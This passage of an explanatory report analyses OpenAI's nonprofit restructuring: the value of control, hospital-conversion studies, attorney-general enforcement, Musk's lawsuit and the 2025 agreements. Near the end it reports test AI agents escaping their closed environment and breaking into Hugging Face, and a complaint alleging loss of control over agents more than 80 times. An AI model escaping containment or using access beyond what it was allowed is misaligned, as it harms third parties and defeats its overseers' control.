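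Hedley and colleagues went further and argued that no price could make up for the loss of control, because the nonprofit could not buy comparable influence over AGI with the money. They compared the plan to a nuclear safety charity selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pay for other good works. Chan Loui and Horwitz were less absolute. They thought the nonprofit could stop being the parent company on three conditions:

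- It receives fair market value for its assets, including payment for lost control and an interest in the value OpenAI expects to create. It should also insist on enough liquid resources to operate.
- More than half of its directors have no economic interest in OpenAI or its partners.
- It monitors, evaluates and reports on AI companies, including OpenAI.

The last condition would keep the nonprofit close to its original purpose but leave it much weaker. A parent company can demand information and replace directors, while an outside monitor relies mostly on what companies choose to disclose. Chan Loui and Horwitz did not say what rights of access the nonprofit should have.

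Paying the nonprofit in shares would also create a conflict of interest. If most of its wealth were OpenAI stock, a critical report on OpenAI could cost the nonprofit billions of dollars. The condition on directors covers their own financial interests but not the nonprofit's. The nonprofit could reduce the conflict by taking part of the price in cash or selling its shares over time.

### What the nonprofit's interest was worth

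A charity cannot simply convert into an ordinary company, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Case Shows Complexity of Navigating Nonprofit Conversions* (2024). It has to sell its assets at fair market value, reached through arm's-length bargaining, which is hard to arrange when the same people are on both sides. Bret Taylor, the chair of the nonprofit's board, promised in October 2024 that the nonprofit would receive "full value for its current stake" (Fortune, 2024), but did not specify what that stake included.

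Horwitz and colleagues counted the nonprofit's ownership share, control of the company and right to future profits among its assets. They wrote that investment bankers typically value control at 20 to 40 percent of a company's worth. Karen Blackistone, a lawyer at an investment firm, told the newsletter Transformer that the law did not require separate payment for control. But Chan Loui and Horwitz told Transformer that the nonprofit was owed for everything of value it lost, including the company's dedication to charitable purposes.

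The table shows how much money depends on this. Its figures for control apply the bankers' percentages to OpenAI's valuations of $157 billion in the fall of 2024 and $300 billion in March 2025.

| What is counted | Value |
|---|---|
| Stake OpenAI reportedly planned to give the nonprofit | $37.5 billion |
| Half of the company at $157 billion | $78.5 billion |
| Control alone at $157 billion | $31.4–62.8 billion |
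| Reported stake plus control at $157 billion | $68.9–100.3 billion |
| Musk's bid, February 2025 | $97.4 billion |
| Control alone at $300 billion | $60–120 billion |

The second figure comes from Chan Loui's reading of the nonprofit's tax return, which reported no "controlled entities". She took this to mean that the nonprofit was entitled to no more than half of future profits. That would limit the value of its profit share but not the price it could ask for control. Adding the bankers' figure for control to the reported $37.5 billion stake also assumes that the stake included nothing for control, but OpenAI had not made clear whether it did.

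Musk's $97.4 billion bid for the nonprofit's interest was about 2.6 times the reported stake of $37.5 billion. The bid failed, but Luigi Zingales, an economist and a host of the Chicago Booth Review podcast, argued that it had set a minimum price. Chan Loui agreed that the board would have to explain why the nonprofit should get any less. The bid is limited evidence of market value, because Musk owned a competitor and might have paid extra to weaken OpenAI. The board also didn't have to accept the highest offer if the buyer would have served the nonprofit's purpose badly. Still, the bid made it harder to defend $37.5 billion as full value.

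The company valuations are also uncertain. OpenAI had no publicly traded shares, and its investors had agreed to prices expecting it to restructure. Michael Labriola, a lawyer who had advised another AI company on fundraising, told Transformer that removing the nonprofit's control would make OpenAI significantly more valuable to investors. Part of the $157 billion valuation may therefore have reflected investors' expectation that the nonprofit would give up control, for which it was supposed to be paid.

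Horwitz and colleagues thought future profits would be the hardest part to value. In their example, investors put in $10 billion and their returns are capped at 100 times that amount, so OpenAI has to make $1 trillion before the nonprofit receives anything. That threshold is probably too high, because later investors had lower caps. Microsoft's was about seven times its investment, before yearly increases. If the threshold was closer to the $250 billion that an OpenAI witness mentioned than to $1 trillion, the nonprofit's claim was worth more than the example suggests.

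### Evidence from hospitals

The price of control matters less if a nonprofit runs an organization much as investors would. Horwitz had spent years studying whether this is true of hospitals. Her 2005 study in *Health Affairs* used American Hospital Association data on every urban acute care hospital in the United States from 1988 to 2000. She classified more than thirty medical services as relatively profitable, relatively unprofitable or variable, and compared which hospitals offered them.

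For-profit hospitals were the most likely to offer profitable services and government hospitals the most likely to offer unprofitable ones, with nonprofits often in between. For-profits also responded more to changes in a service's profitability. Horwitz concluded in *Does Corporate Ownership Matter?*, a working paper from the same research, that differences in the hospitals' objectives explained these patterns better than differences in their access to capital.

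Horwitz and the economist Austin Nichols updated the study in 2022, using hospital surveys from 2014 to 2019 (Healthcare Economist, 2022). Nonprofit hospitals were 6.2 percentage points more likely than comparable for-profits to offer relatively unprofitable services, such as psychiatric care and substance abuse treatment, and government hospitals were 9 points more likely (Healthcare Dive). The study could not establish which type of hospital offered the better mix of services (Medical Economics).

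Horwitz and Nichols (2009), in *Hospital ownership and medical services*, found that the services nonprofit hospitals offered also varied systematically with the share of for-profit hospitals in their market. In *Rural Hospital Ownership* (2011), they found that rural nonprofits with more for-profit competitors offered more services that were profitable and fewer that were unprofitable.

These studies are about hospitals. Horwitz and Nichols do not apply them to OpenAI, and doing so is a stretch. The studies give some reason to think that nonprofit control changes what an organization does, and so is worth paying for. But they also suggest that competition from for-profit companies can reduce this effect, and OpenAI has many for-profit competitors. The studies mostly compare hospitals under different kinds of ownership, so they cannot show what would happen to a single organization if its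 ownership changed.

Conversions are a closer comparison, and Horwitz has studied those too, beginning with Cutler and Horwitz (1998), *Converting Hospitals from Not-for-profit to For-profit Status*. In the 1990s many nonprofit hospitals and health insurers became for-profit companies. Horwitz, Aprill and Chan Loui compared OpenAI with the best-known California case, in which the insurer Blue Cross paid $3.2 billion to establish two health foundations. According to the podcast Ignition by RocketTools, these were the California Endowment and the California HealthCare Foundation, and the safeguards of the time included an independent valuation, a separate fairness assessment by the attorney general and public hearings.

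Horwitz and her co-authors used the case mainly to show how much larger an OpenAI conversion would be. They also mentioned critics' point that investors in the converted health companies made even greater gains soon afterward. A price that is fair when a charity sells can look very low a few years later, which is a good reason for their condition that OpenAI's nonprofit keep an interest in the company's future value.

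The California petitioners wanted OpenAI's assets to go to independent nonprofits, as charitable assets had in the health conversions. That did not happen in the October 2025 restructuring. OpenAI's nonprofit kept control of the company, unlike the health charities, which had sold theirs. But most of its directors also sat on the company's board, so it did not gain the independence of the foundations that replaced the health charities.

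The health conversions are a weaker guide to whether money can replace control of a company. A foundation with $3.2 billion can pay for clinics and public health programs anywhere in California, so it can continue much of a health charity's work without owning an insurer. OpenAI's nonprofit could not use money to decide when OpenAI releases a model or what safety testing it does first, because whoever controlled the company would make those decisions.

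## Who can enforce OpenAI's charitable duties

OpenAI's nonprofit has no shareholders who could sue its directors for neglecting their duties. The people a charity serves usually can't sue either, because they are too many and too loosely defined to have standing, the legal right to bring a particular claim. OpenAI's nonprofit is an extreme case because it exists to benefit all of humanity. If anyone could sue as a beneficiary, the nonprofit could spend its money defending itself against people who disagreed about what was good for humanity.

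Enforcement therefore falls mostly to state attorneys general. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the state's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity".

Donors usually can't sue either. A gift belongs to the charity once given, and a donor who dislikes how the charity uses it can complain to the attorney general. Courts make some exceptions. In *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians* (1964), California's supreme court allowed people with a "special interest" in a charitable trust, such as its trustees, to sue. The court wanted to protect charities from harassing lawsuits by the public, but trustees are few and already responsible for the charity. By the same reasoning, a dissenting director of OpenAI's nonprofit might be able to sue the other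 directors.

Delaware has authority over the nonprofit because OpenAI incorporated it there, and California has authority because the nonprofit operates and holds assets in the state. The California Attorney General's agreement with OpenAI cites a state law for supervising charities, which covers out-of-state nonprofits that do business or hold assets in California. A petition published by the San Francisco Foundation cites California cases to argue that such a charity holds all its assets in trust, and that the attorney general must ensure it uses them for their charitable purpose. But the agreement also says that the directors owe their duties under Delaware law.

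Both states' powers under charity law have the same limit. The Not For Private Gain coalition argued that an attorney general's authority over the mission extends only to the nonprofit's board. If that board cannot control the company, the attorney general cannot use the board to control it.

### Paying for supervision

Horwitz and her co-authors warned early on that regulators had depleted budgets. In May 2025, Horwitz proposed that OpenAI pay for its own oversight because, she told Axios, "the entity has all the money".

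Delaware's review of just one transaction lasted more than a year, and the state hired independent lawyers and a financial adviser, Moelis & Company. An attorney general who also had to monitor how OpenAI tests and releases its models would need ongoing help from technical experts.

The October 2025 agreement with California adopted part of what Horwitz had proposed. The state can hire experts to review major transactions that require advance notice from OpenAI, and the nonprofit must repay the reasonable costs. The repayment does not cover routine monitoring, and it comes out of charitable assets because the nonprofit owes it rather than the company.

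One objection to Horwitz's proposal is that regulators may go easy on an organization that pays them. The agreement reduces this risk by letting the attorney general alone choose the experts the nonprofit pays for.

### Musk's lawsuit

Musk's case tested whether a private person could enforce OpenAI's duties. He sued in August 2024, claiming among other things that OpenAI, Altman and Brockman had breached a charitable trust by turning the nonprofit into a closed, for-profit business. A charitable trust is property that someone holds under an enforceable duty to use it for a stated charitable purpose. Delaware's attorney general told the court in a brief that she was reviewing OpenAI's plans herself. In March 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block the restructuring before trial.

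Gonzalez Rogers (2026) ruled in *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* that Musk had standing. She followed the 2012 Restatement of trusts, which, unlike the 1959 edition, lets the person who creates a charitable trust sue to enforce it. She also relied on a 2005 California case in which a donor had paid for a professorship in heart and chest surgery at UCLA. The court let the donor sue when the university did not appoint anyone qualified.

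OpenAI also objected that Musk had not given the money directly. Most of it had gone through donor-advised funds, accounts whose sponsors own the money and can reject the donor's advice on how to use it. Gonzalez Rogers found that Musk kept his standing because he had advised the sponsors to give to OpenAI and they had done so. She wrote that a different rule would make many charitable trusts harder to enforce.

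She also rejected the argument that California's statute on who may enforce a charitable trust did not apply to a Delaware nonprofit. OpenAI had built up its assets in California and had its main office and activities there. This part of the ruling also helps California's attorney general, because it suggests that incorporating in Delaware does not keep a charity outside California's law.

The ruling on standing favors donors, but it is one federal trial judge's reading of state law, and California's courts don't have to follow it. It relies on the Restatements of trusts and does not cite the 2021 volume on charities that Horwitz helped write.

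OpenAI's other defense was that no charitable trust had ever existed. Under the 2012 Restatement, a gift to a charity for its general purposes does not create a trust, but a gift for a specific purpose, such as medical research at a hospital, does. OpenAI said Musk's gifts were general. Musk said he had given on the terms that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit and be open source. Gonzalez Rogers left the question for trial. She did not think it mattered that these terms matched what OpenAI already said about itself, since a gift for medical research also matches what a research hospital already does.

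Geeta Kohli Tewari, who teaches business law in Delaware, told Fortune (2025) that without a binding contract, a donor like Musk cannot stop a nonprofit from converting to a for-profit. This is a good argument against Musk, who had to prove a promise made to him. It is not a good argument against Horwitz, because she and Chan Loui rely on the purpose in the nonprofit's certificate, which they describe as a promise to the public. An attorney general could enforce that purpose even if no donor had ever attached a condition to a gift.

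After a three-week trial, the jury deliberated for less than two hours and found that Musk had brought his claims for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment too late. It answered only the first question on the verdict form, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). The verdict was advisory, but the judge then dismissed the claims, as Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026) reports.

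Musk said he had not discovered the wrongdoing until 2023. Before trial, OpenAI had pointed to a term sheet for the for-profit partnership, which Altman sent him in August 2018, and a draft announcement from March 2019. In September 2020 Musk wrote publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". When a charity changes gradually, a private plaintiff such as a donor may not know which step is worth suing over until it is too late to challenge the earlier ones.

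The jury's finding concerned when Musk should have sued, so it has little bearing on whether an attorney general could still bring a claim. The verdict did not settle whether a trust existed. It also left open whether OpenAI had strayed from its founding mission, as Murray and Andhov (2026) pointed out in *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*.

The case also shows why states hesitate to let private people enforce a charity's duties. Musk owned a competitor and had tried to buy the nonprofit's interest. About three weeks before the trial, OpenAI accused him of trying to take over the nonprofit "for his personal gain" and asked both attorneys general to investigate him, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026). Such a plaintiff can still be right about the law, but has reasons to pursue remedies that would not help the charity.

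### The October 2025 agreements

The attorneys general negotiated with OpenAI instead of suing it. In late October 2025, both announced they would not object to the recapitalization, in return for a list of commitments. Most of the commitments are the same in both states.

The nonprofit holds Class N shares, which give it the sole power to appoint the company's directors. It can also remove them, but Not For Private Gain noted that this power is not exclusive. Someone else could therefore remove a director for putting the mission first, although the nonprofit would choose the replacement. The company also needs the nonprofit's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or issue new shares that carry votes for directors.

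On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may attend the company's board meetings but may not be one of its directors.

The value of these terms depends on what counts as a safety or security issue, and OpenAI has not published its interpretation. A decision to release a model with a known flaw clearly qualifies, but it is much less clear that decisions about advertising or the pace of new data centers do, though either could affect whether AGI benefits humanity.

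The nonprofit must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the company's mission or a reduction in its own rights. Delaware also gets advance notice of significant changes. The right to notice does not let either state block a change, so a state that objected would probably have to go to court. California's agreement makes this easier by naming a court in San Francisco for disputes, and OpenAI cannot end the agreement without the state's consent. Senior people from the company must also meet the attorney general's staff every quarter.

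The only parties to this agreement are the attorney general and the nonprofit. The company's promises appear as the nonprofit's statements about what will happen, which fits the coalition's argument that charity law reaches the company only through the nonprofit. A deputy general counsel of OpenAI OpCo, LLC, one of the businesses the nonprofit is supposed to supervise, signed for the nonprofit.

The attorneys general also had interests of their own. California's agreement keeps OpenAI's headquarters in the state and includes praise for the company's jobs and tax revenue. The two attorneys general represented humanity in this negotiation, but they were elected state officials, and much of humanity has no stake in where OpenAI pays its taxes. Neither official necessarily traded safety for jobs, but a court hearing a charity case would have had less reason to include such terms in its order.

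### What the nonprofit received

The nonprofit received about 26 percent of the company, a stake then worth $130 billion, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California*. That is about three and a half times the $37.5 billion that OpenAI had reportedly planned to give it, mostly because OpenAI's valuation had risen. The planned amount was already about 24 percent of the $157 billion that OpenAI was worth in the fall of 2024. The larger improvement is that the nonprofit kept much of its control in addition to receiving shares.

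In return, the nonprofit gave up its claim to all profits above the investors' caps. Whether this was a good trade depends on how much money OpenAI makes. Suppose, as a simplification, that investors would have received the first $250 billion of profits and the nonprofit everything after that. If OpenAI eventually distributed $300 billion, the old claim would be worth $50 billion and a 26 percent share would be worth $78 billion. If it distributed $2 trillion, the old claim would be worth $1.75 trillion and the share $520 billion. The nonprofit therefore does better under the new arrangement unless OpenAI becomes enormously profitable, which is the possibility the caps were meant to address.

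The table compares the outcome with the three conditions that Chan Loui and Horwitz set in February 2025. They did not make this comparison themselves, and they wrote the conditions for a nonprofit that had lost control of the company.

| Condition | Terms of October 2025 | Position in fall 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Value:** fair market value, a share in future growth and enough liquid resources | About 26 percent of the company, then worth $130 billion | Stake worth close to $200 billion; at least $1 billion of spending planned over a year |
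| **Independence:** most directors have no economic interest in OpenAI or its partners | At least two directors who serve only on the nonprofit's board | Two such directors out of 11 |
| **Purpose:** the nonprofit monitors, evaluates and reports on AI companies | Safety committee can halt releases; the company reports yearly on its progress | Committee had formally requested two delays; no yearly report by September |

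The outcome comes closest to meeting the condition on value, though even that is uncertain because the nonprofit lost its claim to profits above the caps. On the condition about purpose, the power to stop a release is stronger than any power an outside monitor would have had, but the company writes the public report on its own progress. The outcome is weakest on independence. The agreement requires most of the company's directors to be independent, but the company's board decides who qualifies, and the rule doesn't cover the nonprofit's board.

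### The first year

Not For Private Gain (2026) reviewed OpenAI's compliance term by term in September. The coalition had opposed the restructuring and regards it as a major loss for the public, but it found OpenAI compliant or presumably compliant on most terms. It could only presume compliance on some terms because many of the documents and meetings are not public.

On 9 September 2026, the nonprofit met its deadline for a second separate director by appointing Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. The *OpenAI Report Card* called this the bare minimum. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined in the summer, serve on both boards and run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. The agreement requires annual training on fiduciary duties for directors who serve on both boards, but the company's chief compliance officer helps provide it.

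The nonprofit has been slow to spend. In March 2026 it made its first full-time hires and said it would spend at least $1 billion over the next year on life sciences, the economic effects of AI, resilience to AI's risks, and communities. That is about half a percent of its stake. A private foundation would have to spend about 5 percent, or $10 billion, but that rule does not apply to OpenAI's nonprofit because it is a public charity. A new organization whose wealth is mostly in one company's shares has some excuse for starting slowly.

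The nonprofit's supervision of the company is harder to judge. Kolter testified at Musk's trial that the safety committee had formally asked for two model delays, that its requests for information had caused other delays, and that nobody had resisted. This is the best available evidence that the nonprofit's control has some effect. But the committee consists of part-time directors, and the coalition found no public sign that it had its own staff. At the same trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and said the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

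In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that about 700 AI agents it was testing had escaped their closed environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests on 27 June but advised that the tests didn't need to stop. After the agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, OpenAI patched it and resumed testing three days later.

The coalition rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the rule that directors may consider only the mission in safety decisions. The rating is fair, but a violation would be hard to prove, because even a very bad safety decision doesn't break the rule unless financial interests influenced the directors. The public also doesn't know whether the safety committee heard about the earlier warning signs.

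Horwitz told Axios in May 2025 that she didn't think "we're done seeing attorney general involvement". California opened a formal investigation in August 2026 and served a subpoena in late September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The state sued both the nonprofit and the company on 16 November.

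In the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Attorney General Rob Bonta said that the concessions his office had secured would ensure that OpenAI prioritized safety. The department's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) accuses OpenAI of putting growth and rapid development first. It alleges that OpenAI admitted that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that the company answered subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages. If OpenAI did answer the subpoenas that way, the regular meetings had not given the state the information it needed.

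OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singled out one company for a problem that every major AI lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The company said it had published detailed technical and independent reports on the incident, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the attorney general.

The title page of the complaint cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which apply to businesses of any kind. Under those laws the state can sue the company directly, without showing that the nonprofit's directors failed in their duties. The suit could therefore change how OpenAI tests its models without the court deciding what OpenAI's charitable purpose requires. The state also seeks civil penalties, and any imposed on the nonprofit would come out of the charitable assets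 the attorney general is supposed to protect.
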